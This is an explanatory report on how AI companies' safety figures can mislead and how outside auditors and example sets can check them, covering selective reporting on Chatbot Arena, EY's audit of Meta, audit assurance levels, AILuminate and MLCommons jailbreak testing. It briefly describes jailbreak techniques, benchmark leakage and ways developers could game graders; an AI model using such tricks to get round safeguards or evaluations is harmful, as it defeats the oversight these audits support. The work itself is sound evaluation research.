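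Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Under the theory of unravelling, they would have disclosed nearly everything. They withheld more when they expected to benefit more from silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose half the customers of the three AI companies make this mistake and assume that a silent company has the average failure rate of 8.7%, while the other half correctly infer 20%. On average, customers then expect the worst company to fail 14.3% of the time, so it benefits from silence even though every condition about cost and verification holds.

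People who play a game repeatedly and learn the hidden answer can discover that silence usually means bad news. Chatbot users have little chance to correct their assumptions this way, because they almost never learn the failure rates that developers chose not to publish. Regulators and large business customers may be more sceptical than the game's players, but the experiment didn't test them.

A column about this research on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI safety, a regulator could publish a table of standard measurements and mark the ones each company has not disclosed. Customers would then see what is missing without having to know which figures to look for.

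### Publishing only the best results

A company can also mislead readers by measuring many things and publishing only the flattering results. Milgrom considered a salesman who can report only a few facts, because buyers can't absorb more, and who picks the most favourable ones. Buyers know how many facts he has, so they assume that each one he left out is no better than the worst he reported.

For example, a company might test ten safeguards and announce only that three of them reduced harmful replies by 80%, 70% and 60%. Readers should assume that none of the other seven achieved more than 60%, but if they don't know those seven were tested, they will have far too much confidence in the company's safeguards.

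Selective reporting can also make chance look like progress. Suppose a company compares 20 independent measures before and after an update that has no effect. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The company could publish only that result, report it accurately, and still mislead readers.

Chatbot Arena shows how selective reporting can work, although it ranks chatbots by popularity rather than safety. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

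Singh and colleagues studied data on two million of these contests. They found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google in the same period. Another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. The practice was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post by the site's operator, LMArena, reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models.

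Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a model to measure how much a developer could gain from this. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the normal margin of error. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from chance. If it entered 27 identical models with the same margin of error, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

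The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe the results of their simulation inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new users vote on the released model.

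The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena's estimate is for identical models, so it includes only the effect of luck. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also includes real differences between versions, which let a developer find the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues had seen such a difference on the live site, where two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

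Arena's argument is reasonable if the developer releases the model it tested and voters' preferences match what users need, but neither is guaranteed. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement that Willison reproduced that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for ignoring the unpublished scores, which could have helped people judge how well companies were building useful models.

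Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, while Arena is defending its own reputation. Arena denies that it favoured large companies. It says any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But even if every developer had the same opportunity, readers would see only the scores of the versions developers released.

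Selective reporting could be more harmful in safety testing. Arena keeps collecting votes, so a lucky score should fall over time, but a company may run a safety test only once. Even repeating the test wouldn't reveal the categories a company left out. If a chatbot improved on self-harm and got worse on eating disorders, the company could repeat the self-harm test every month and truthfully report the same improvement. The former consumer-protection officials raised this concern when they questioned OpenAI's choice of mental-health categories. OpenAI could have answered it by publishing a full list of the categories it had measured.

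Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's April 2026 policy is milder. It still allows private tests and gives the results only to the developer. If the developer later releases the model, Arena labels its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

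Arena is stricter with models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, it won't stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. An AI company could make the same commitment about safety by announcing which figures it will publish, and when, before it knows the results.

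## How can an outside assurance provider check a claim and report on it?

Even if a company commits in advance to publishing certain safety figures, readers still have to trust that the figures are right. An assurance provider can check them against evidence the public never sees. Accountants have long done this for financial statements. In 2022, the accounting firm EY did it for Meta's figures on harmful content on Facebook and Instagram. This is the closest precedent for checking an AI company's figures on live use.

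### Checking a prevalence claim step by step

Suppose a company announces that "only 0.1% of our chatbot's replies are harmful" and asks an outside provider to check. "Harmful" is too vague, so the provider and the company first agree on a precise claim, such as "From 1 to 7 June, 0.10% of the chatbot's written replies in English encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine." They also agree on how large an error must be to matter, a threshold accountants call materiality. They decide the figure would be misleading if the true rate were 0.20% or higher.

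The provider then examines the metric definition. A doctor might point out that the company's rule doesn't count advice to halve a dose, which can be as dangerous as advice to stop. The provider also asks which replies the company left out, such as those in voice conversations. It can either give its own opinion on whether the definition captures the harm, or accept the definition and check only that the company followed it. Readers need to know which it did, because a company can calculate a metric correctly even when the metric is badly chosen.

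Next, the provider traces the figure back to the logs, the company's server records of each reply. It finds the table that contains the 0.10%, then the program that produced the table, then the individual replies. This won't reveal replies that never entered the calculation, so the provider also starts with known replies and checks that they were included. For example, its staff could talk to the chatbot from ordinary accounts and look for their conversations in the data.

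A small gap in the data can greatly change the measured rate of harmful replies. Suppose the company counted 200 million replies, of which 200,000 (0.10%) were harmful, but left out another 250,000, about one in 800, because a different team handles replies that users report. If 200,000 of the missing replies were harmful, the true rate is 0.20%, double the published figure.

The provider also needs experts to re-grade a sample of replies without seeing the company's grades. A random sample would contain only about one harmful reply in every thousand, so it makes sense to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. Suppose doctors find that 300 of 500 flagged replies are harmful, as are five of 10,000 unflagged ones. Across 200 million replies, the company's grader would have caught about 120,000 harmful replies and missed about 100,000, which gives a harmful-reply rate of 0.11%.

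The published figure is nearly right, but only because the false alarms and the misses happen to cancel out. The provider should report both kinds of error, since they might not cancel out in a new version of the chatbot. With only five misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.18%, though even the upper end is less than double the claimed rate.

The doctors have to read real people's conversations to do this. They could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices that the company issues. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest both arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies.

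The provider then recalculates the rate with its own program, because rerunning the company's program would repeat any mistake in it. Some companies already do this internally. Meta (2022), for example, describes computing its content figures at least twice with separate programs and investigating any difference above 0.1% before publication.

The provider also tests the company's controls, the procedures that prevent mistakes and tampering. If one engineer can raise the grader's threshold without approval, the reported rate can fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The provider might pick several recent changes to the grader and ask who approved each one.

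Finally, the provider states its conclusion and the limits of its work. It might report that the true rate for written English replies in that week was less than double the published 0.10%, and that it did not examine other languages or whether any user came to harm. To check a claim that harmful replies fell by 70%, the provider would have to repeat the work for the periods before and after the change, because the grader's error rates may differ between them.

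### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two providers could approve the same figure after doing very different amounts of work, so accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, explains the difference under the international standard ISAE 3000.

For reasonable assurance, the provider gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though never zero. It then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company has stated the figure fairly. For limited assurance, it runs fewer tests or uses smaller samples, and concludes only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material error. The same size of error counts as material in both cases.

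For the chatbot claim, a provider giving limited assurance might interview the data team, check the arithmetic and compare 0.10% with the figures for earlier months. For reasonable assurance, the provider would also have to re-grade replies and test the controls thoroughly.

ICAEW warns that limited assurance can mean very different things outside finance. An accountant who reviews a company's half-year accounts usually knows its systems from the last annual audit. Double-entry bookkeeping also exposes many errors as mismatches, because it records each transaction in two places. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet.

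A chatbot's harm rate is more like the carbon footprint. The company wrote the definition itself and may have few earlier figures for comparison, and a harmful reply that the grader misses creates no discrepancy in the records. ICAEW advises providers to describe their work in plain English, and readers of a limited-assurance report should check that description to see whether anyone re-graded any conversations.

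### What EY checked at Meta

Meta publishes quarterly figures on how it enforces its content rules. One of them, prevalence, is the estimated share of content views that show rule-breaking content. In the last quarter of 2021, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.02% to 0.03%, or two to three views in every 10,000.

Meta promised an outside audit of these figures in August 2020 (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). The official testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), and Meta published the results in May 2022. The whole process took 21 months and covered one quarter's figures, so an AI company that changes its model every few weeks would need a faster process.

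Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that Meta gave EY all the necessary data and documents and made dozens of employees available. EY inspected records, recalculated figures, questioned staff and studied the systems that produce the metrics.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes an opinion from EY, which gave reasonable assurance that Meta's controls were suitably designed at the end of 2021 and that the quarter's metrics were fairly stated "in all material respects". EY did this without publishing anyone's posts, which is good evidence that a provider can trace and recalculate metrics from a large set of private data and test the controls over it.

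But EY gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly. Meta says that at least two people review each item in its prevalence samples and that a third settles disagreements, but this description is in an appendix that EY did not examine. If the reviewers missed half of the hate speech they saw and raised no false alarms, the true prevalence would be 0.04% to 0.06%, twice what Meta reported. EY's opinion would still be correct because Meta had properly calculated its figures from the labels it had.

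EY also left open whether Meta had chosen the right metrics, because it judged the figures against criteria Meta had specified. It warned that other acceptable ways of measuring could give materially different results.

One of the metrics EY checked was Meta's "proactive rate", the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. The rate for hate speech on Facebook was 95.9%, and Meta treats it as an indicator of how well it detects violations. But the rate excludes violations that nobody found. If Meta removes 100 hateful posts, 96 of which it found first, the rate is 96% whether ten other hateful posts stay up or 10,000 do. An accountant can confirm that the 95.9% figure is correct without showing that it is a good measure of detection.

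Prevalence is a better measure because Meta estimates it from a sample of all views, including views of content that nobody reported. But it gives a mild insult the same weight as a death threat, and an abusive comment that only its target sees adds just one view. For some of the worst harms, including child sexual exploitation, Meta published no prevalence figure.

Meta had asked a different group whether its metrics were meaningful. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* says that this group, a panel of academics called the Data Transparency Advisory Group, published its assessment in May 2019. Meta added Instagram to the report six months later, so the panel couldn't have reviewed all the figures that EY checked.

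Readers could easily have overestimated what EY established. Sarang wrote that the assessment "looked at the accuracy of the metrics we report", which might suggest that EY checked how much hate speech was on Facebook. In the same post, Sarang said that Meta would start measuring the accuracy of its enforcement decisions, which would help fill the gap.

If EY did the same work on OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, it could confirm that OpenAI had counted the flagged users correctly, but it would need clinicians to find out whether those users showed such signs.

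### Auditing a whole AI company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine much more than a set of figures. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover risks including emotional dependence on AI, psychosis and self-harm. The proposal's 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim, include Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who criticised the company's mental-health statistics.

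Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't establish trust. Companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, and the public often lacks the expertise to interpret the rest. Published documents also rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to grow, partly because companies may use some of their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders can't test them.

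This is a convincing argument for auditing users' conversations and the details of safeguards, but a much weaker one for keeping metric definitions and error rates private. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should disclose more than they do, so companies shouldn't use audits as an excuse to publish less.

They also worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. The 0.10% figure might be correct for the main chatbot while a version built for one business customer has weaker safeguards. The company might also relax a filter the day after the audit. Auditors should examine all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and the audit's conclusions should lapse when something important changes.

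The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an audit can make its readers:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can establish | What auditors still take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal information | There are no glaring problems with that system | Most of what the company tells them | Possible now |
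| AAL-2: moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | In the areas examined, the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | The areas examined are typical, and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high | Years; full access to models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment would come to light, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
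| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Even deliberate, well-funded deception would come to light | Very little, apart from unknown ways to evade the checks | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They very tentatively estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

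For the chatbot claim, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have to accept the company's word that its logs were complete. An AAL-2 auditor could check a sample of the logs but might not notice if the company had carefully deleted the worst conversations. Auditors would need the continuous access of AAL-3 or the tamper-evident logs of AAL-4 to rule out such deletions.

AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the accounting term, but the AALs also reflect how much of the company the auditors examined. EY gave reasonable assurance about Meta's published metrics, but its work revealed little about the rest of Meta's safety practices. Readers of an AI audit need to know both how thoroughly the provider checked a figure and how much of the company it examined.

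### Who should find the facts

Re-grading conversations takes different skills from deciding whether the results support the company's claim. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls these jobs fact generation and evidence analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong. He classes METR's tests of dangerous capabilities as fact generation and its review of Anthropic's sabotage report as evidence analysis. He doubts that one organisation should do both, and he criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them.

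The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists. For the chatbot claim, doctors could re-grade the replies, a statistician could estimate the rate, and the lead auditor could judge whether the company's announcement was fair.

Shlegeris also expects AI companies to supply most of the facts for an overall risk assessment. That may be unavoidable when assessing how dangerous a whole company is. For a prevalence claim, the EY case shows the weakness of relying on the company's facts, since even a perfect analysis of Meta's labels wouldn't reveal that they were wrong. The provider should at least arrange its own re-grading.

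### What the public report must contain

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The public would always learn the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions in a standard format. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to redact.

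With only those three items, the public would have to take the auditor's reasoning on trust. Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism. Some laundering is necessary to protect users' conversations, but a provider can reduce it by publishing every number that exposes nobody. A useful public report on the chatbot claim would contain at least the following:

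| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and metric definition | 0.10% of written English replies from 1 to 7 June encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine |
| Who did the work, and their interests | The doctors' qualifications, how the company chose the provider and who paid it |
| The level of assurance | Reasonable |
| The access given and refused | All the written replies in English, but no voice conversations |
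| What the provider checked and what it accepted | It re-graded 10,500 replies but accepted the company's method of identifying English |
| The results | 60% of flagged replies were harmful, as were five of 10,000 unflagged ones |
| The conclusion and any reservations | The true rate was less than double the claim, but the rule ignores advice to reduce a dose |
| When the conclusion lapses | When the company changes the model, the grader or the definition |

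Most evaluation reports leave out some of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers to propose a standard format. An audit card describes who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the evaluators' reasons for their choices, their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

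Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. They judged only how fully each report described the work, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could still get full marks for that item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested but only 0.35 for evaluators' access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen of the 20 did not describe access at all.

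All seven reports by the outside evaluators METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The only three reports that gave any of this information came from AI developers. A report from an outside evaluator therefore may not help readers judge how independent the evaluator is.

### Where industry and independent authors differ

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry group of AI developers, use outside assessors. OpenAI published its advice to evaluators in May 2026.

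| | Brundage and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the methods? | The auditor | The report should justify the choice | The developer or the assessor, depending on the purpose | The evaluator, but capability tests should include a run with OpenAI's own tool |
| How much access? | Deep, and more at higher levels | The report should state it | The minimum necessary | The report should describe the system tested |
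| Does the evaluator disclose payment and conflicts of interest? | Yes | Yes | No stated requirement | Not on OpenAI's list |

The biggest difference is over access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, partly to protect training data and the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues also want strong security, but their auditors could examine anything in the company at AAL-3 and above. If the developer decides the minimum, an assessor may never learn about data it would have asked for, such as the conversations missing from the 0.10% figure.

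The two also disagree about who counts as independent. The forum says that a company's own staff can do some open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues say that internal auditors can't provide credible assurance on their own. The forum's report covers extreme risks such as biological weapons and leaves out broader auditing, so its members might accept different rules for a claim about everyday harm.

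The forum notes that checking documents has limits, because documents describe how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may not match how the safeguards work in practice. It doesn't list what a public report should contain.

OpenAI does provide a list, and parts of it are more detailed than the independent proposals. OpenAI asks evaluators to report which tools a model could use, how many attempts it had, and how much time and computing it used. These conditions can change a result considerably. In a UK AISI test of hacking skills, raising the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

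OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own software for AI agents. This could make the test tougher, because a model with better tools is more likely to reveal a dangerous ability. The request may seem like interference, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, but evaluators can still use other methods too.

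OpenAI's list is less useful for claims about live use. It covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, but not how to sample users' conversations or check a classifier's error rates. An evaluator could follow the whole list and still leave readers unable to judge a figure like 0.07% of users.

A provider must also decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company has no adequate reason for refusing, as financial auditors do. Shlegeris points out that this can backfire. The website AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees then considered the site less credible. For the chatbot claim, the provider could avoid this by stating that the company withheld its voice conversations, giving the company's reason,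 and declining to confirm any figure that includes them.

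## What can a published set of examples prove?

An assurance report can state that 60% of flagged replies were harmful without showing any of them, so readers can't tell whether they would have judged the replies the same way. The assurance provider could publish a small number of test items or graded replies, called an example set, and keep the rest hidden. The provider would choose the examples, because a company could leave out its most embarrassing ones.

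No published proposal seems to take exactly this form, but it combines ideas that people have already proposed or used. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a test's content private and making its design public. One of their models is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict later grades. The LessWrong post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the tests private and share the results. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests already calls for companies to provide at least one example item. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI tests with companies and academics,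 comes closest to the full proposal, because it publishes some prompts from a safety test it runs on other organisations' chatbots.

Truong and colleagues would hide more than is justified for a safety claim. The "content" they would withhold includes the rule for deciding whether an answer is right and the method for combining answers into a score, although elsewhere they want scoring criteria to be public. Without those rules, a reader can't interpret "0.10% of replies were harmful". The guidance from ISED, the Canadian innovation department, is better because it tells evaluators to explain precisely what they measure and how they calculate it, so that readers can judge whether the metric captures what it is meant to.

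### Showing readers what counts as harmful

Examples can reveal a weakness in a definition that readers might otherwise miss. AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test for chatbots, covers 12 hazards, including medical advice without a disclaimer. A reply with medical advice passes if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and tells the user to consult a professional. Graders don't check whether the advice is correct, so a reply that wrongly tells a patient to halve a dose could pass if it includes the warning and the referral. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) states this rule openly, but it is one line in a long list. A doctor who saw such a reply graded "acceptable" would notice the problem immediately.

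To show readers how its grading rule works, the provider should pick examples deliberately. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 97% chance of containing only harmless replies, and readers will learn almost nothing about the rule from those. They would learn much more from the mildest reply that the grader counted as harmful and the worst reply that it passed. Each example needs to include the prompt, the reply, the grade and the reason for the grade.

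The provider should also include cases on which its own experts disagreed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer MLCommons test for which nine people independently graded the same 40 replies. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.54 on whether a reply treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help with that behaviour. Readers who saw only the final verdicts would think the definition was clearer than it is.

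### How many examples it takes to check a rate

A few well-chosen examples can start a useful argument about a definition, but they can't show how often a chatbot fails. To show that, the provider must draw many examples at random.

In OpenAI's test conversations about psychosis and mania, the updated ChatGPT complied with policy 92% of the time. If a provider published 30 random replies from a test with the same compliance rate, the chance that none of them would be a failure is 0.92^30, or about 8%. About one in 12 honest providers would therefore publish a set of examples with no failures, even though their chatbot failed 8% of the time.

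The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a random sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A reader who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 items and 1% for 300.

Checking a specific failure rate takes more items than ruling out a very high one. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a provider needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² items. For a claimed rate of 8% and a margin of three percentage points, that is about 314 items.

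| Random items | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is 8% | Margin of error around 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 8% | About 10 points |
| 100 | 3% | 0.02% | 5 points |
| 314 | 1% | Less than one in a billion | 3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero | 1 point |

A random sample of a test's items estimates the failure rate on that test, not the rate in ordinary use. The mental-health tests in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, are deliberately difficult, so even 3,000 random items from them wouldn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

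### Sampling for rare harms

Random samples work badly when a harm is rare. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 10,000 users will include only about seven who do. A provider that found seven could conclude only that the true share was between about 0.03% and 0.14%.

The provider can get a more precise estimate by sampling flagged and unflagged users separately. Suppose its system flags 1,000 of every million users. Clinicians review 500 flagged users and find signs in 300, which implies 600 cases per million. They also review 10,000 unflagged users and find one case, which implies about 100 more per million. The estimate is again 0.07%, but the plausible range is now about 0.06% to 0.12%.

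Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one missed case. If the clinicians had happened to find three, the estimate would have been 0.09%. The provider could reduce this uncertainty by reviewing more users who scored just below the system's threshold, where missed cases are more likely.

The provider can mislead readers if it publishes examples from this kind of sample without explanation. If it released 20 flagged cases and 20 unflagged ones, about 12 of the 40 would show signs of psychosis or mania, and a reader might conclude that 30% of users are in crisis. The provider has to state how many users were in each group and how many it sampled from each.

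### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

The AILuminate test has both public examples and a hidden set large enough to measure a rate. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write new prompts, then drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of the 12 hazards. Anyone can download about 1,200 of the practice prompts, and MLCommons provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade chatbots.

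Because both sets come from the same pool, the practice prompts should be about as difficult as the official ones. A developer can use them to find faults, and a critic can use them to judge whether the test's questions are sensible. The prompts represent two kinds of user, one who asks for something harmful directly and one who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They don't represent an expert attacker, who Ghosh and colleagues expect would get far more harmful replies.

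The size of the hidden set limits which grades it can support. To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a chatbot may break the rules in no more than 0.1% of its replies. Across 12,000 prompts, with one reply to each, that allows 12 bad replies. MLCommons applies the same threshold to each hazard separately. A chatbot with one bad reply in 1,000 on suicide and self-harm would earn "Excellent" for that hazard, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.47%.

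The lower grades compare a chatbot with a reference score, which MLCommons takes from the two best small open models. A chatbot graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many bad replies as the reference. A reader who sees only the grade can't work out the actual rate of bad replies.

MLCommons also keeps secret which AI models grade the replies. If developers knew, they could use the same models to filter their chatbot's output and get a perfect score without making it perfectly safe. Ghosh and colleagues report that the automated grader is the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the grader to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so it raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, a chatbot that never broke a rule would appear to have about 120 bad replies, ten times the limit for "Excellent". Readers could detect this kind of error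 from graded replies but not from the public prompts alone.

### Results in public and details under control

MLCommons keeps its Jailbreak Benchmark more secret because the prompts could help attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons gave eight openly available models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and then repeated the requests using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

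The published results include an overall grade for each model and how much its safety changed under attack. Results for each hazard and type of attack appear only as averages across the models. MLCommons also published its grading rules and the automated grader's error rates. It withheld the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the identity of the grading models. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, this has included a review of the attacks by one of MLCommons' own member organisations, a weaker check than a review by an outsider.

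Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results for each hazard because they can't yet give a margin of error for them. Their caution is justified, because with only 24 requests per hazard, a model that gave no unsafe replies could still have a true failure rate of nearly 12%. Even the averages depend on very few cases. Without jailbreaks, the unsafe rate for violent crime was 1.56%, or three replies out of 192.

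Rewriting the same request in many ways adds less evidence than it seems to. If MLCommons put all 24 requests for a hazard through the 11 attacks it reports on, each model would give 264 replies. But a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between the replies to them. If the correlation is 0.5, the 264 replies contain only as much information as 44 independent ones.

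The requests also aren't a random sample. MLCommons tried the AILuminate practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. It favoured prompts that most of the models handled safely, and two reviewers then picked the clearest ones. This is a sensible way to find requests where a jailbreak could make a difference, but the resulting percentages don't apply to harmful requests in general. Developers can obtain the practice set, so they may have seen the requests. MLCommons plans to use the hidden official prompts in future.

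Because MLCommons published its grader's error rates, readers can spot an inconsistency that the grades alone would not reveal. The grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the replies that people had labelled safe. If it did the same throughout the benchmark, it would flag 37.9% of a perfectly safe model's replies, yet the eight models averaged only 18.65% under attack. The error rates therefore can't hold for the whole benchmark, perhaps because the labelled replies were harder to grade.

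A few graded replies would also help explain why three of the eight models seemed safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the grader may have misread their replies. An outsider who could read even ten replies from each model, with the dangerous details removed, might be able to tell which explanation is right.

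### ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize Foundation has used both public and hidden tasks in three versions of ARC-AGI, which tests how well AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI isn't a safety test, but its designers also have to show people what the test is like without revealing the test itself. The set sizes below come from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) for the first two versions and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for the third. The last column comes from the foundation's current testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*.

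| Version | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Private tasks | Accepted gap between public and semi-private scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 | 100 | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 120 | 120 | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games | 15 points |

The semi-private level exists because companies run their best models on their own computers, so the foundation has to send them its tasks to test those models. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the tasks, and it doesn't let models search the web during the test. The foundation and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) both acknowledge that some leakage is still possible. The private tasks are for competition entries that run offline, and only a few trusted parties can access these tasks.

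An assurance provider that tests a chatbot on the company's servers faces the same risk. Suppose it has 12,000 hidden prompts and publishes 300 a year. Publishing them all would take 40 years, but the company receives every prompt the first time the provider runs the full test.

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small interactive games, and the foundation deliberately made the public games unlike the hidden ones. The designers feared that developers would otherwise build systems for this one kind of game. This had happened when they hired researchers to build software around a few public games. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another.

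The public games therefore can't show how well a system would do on the hidden ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on all 25 public games and warns that these results establish nothing about the hidden sets. It also isn't clear which set is harder. The March 2026 paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, while the foundation's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and gives no reason for the change.

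A provider that checks a safety claim shouldn't publish unrepresentative examples. They make it harder for developers to train for the test, but they also prevent readers from judging whether the hidden items measure the right harm. AILuminate draws its public and hidden items at random from a single pool, which makes that easier to judge but gives developers more to train on.

### Keeping the examples fair and the test usable

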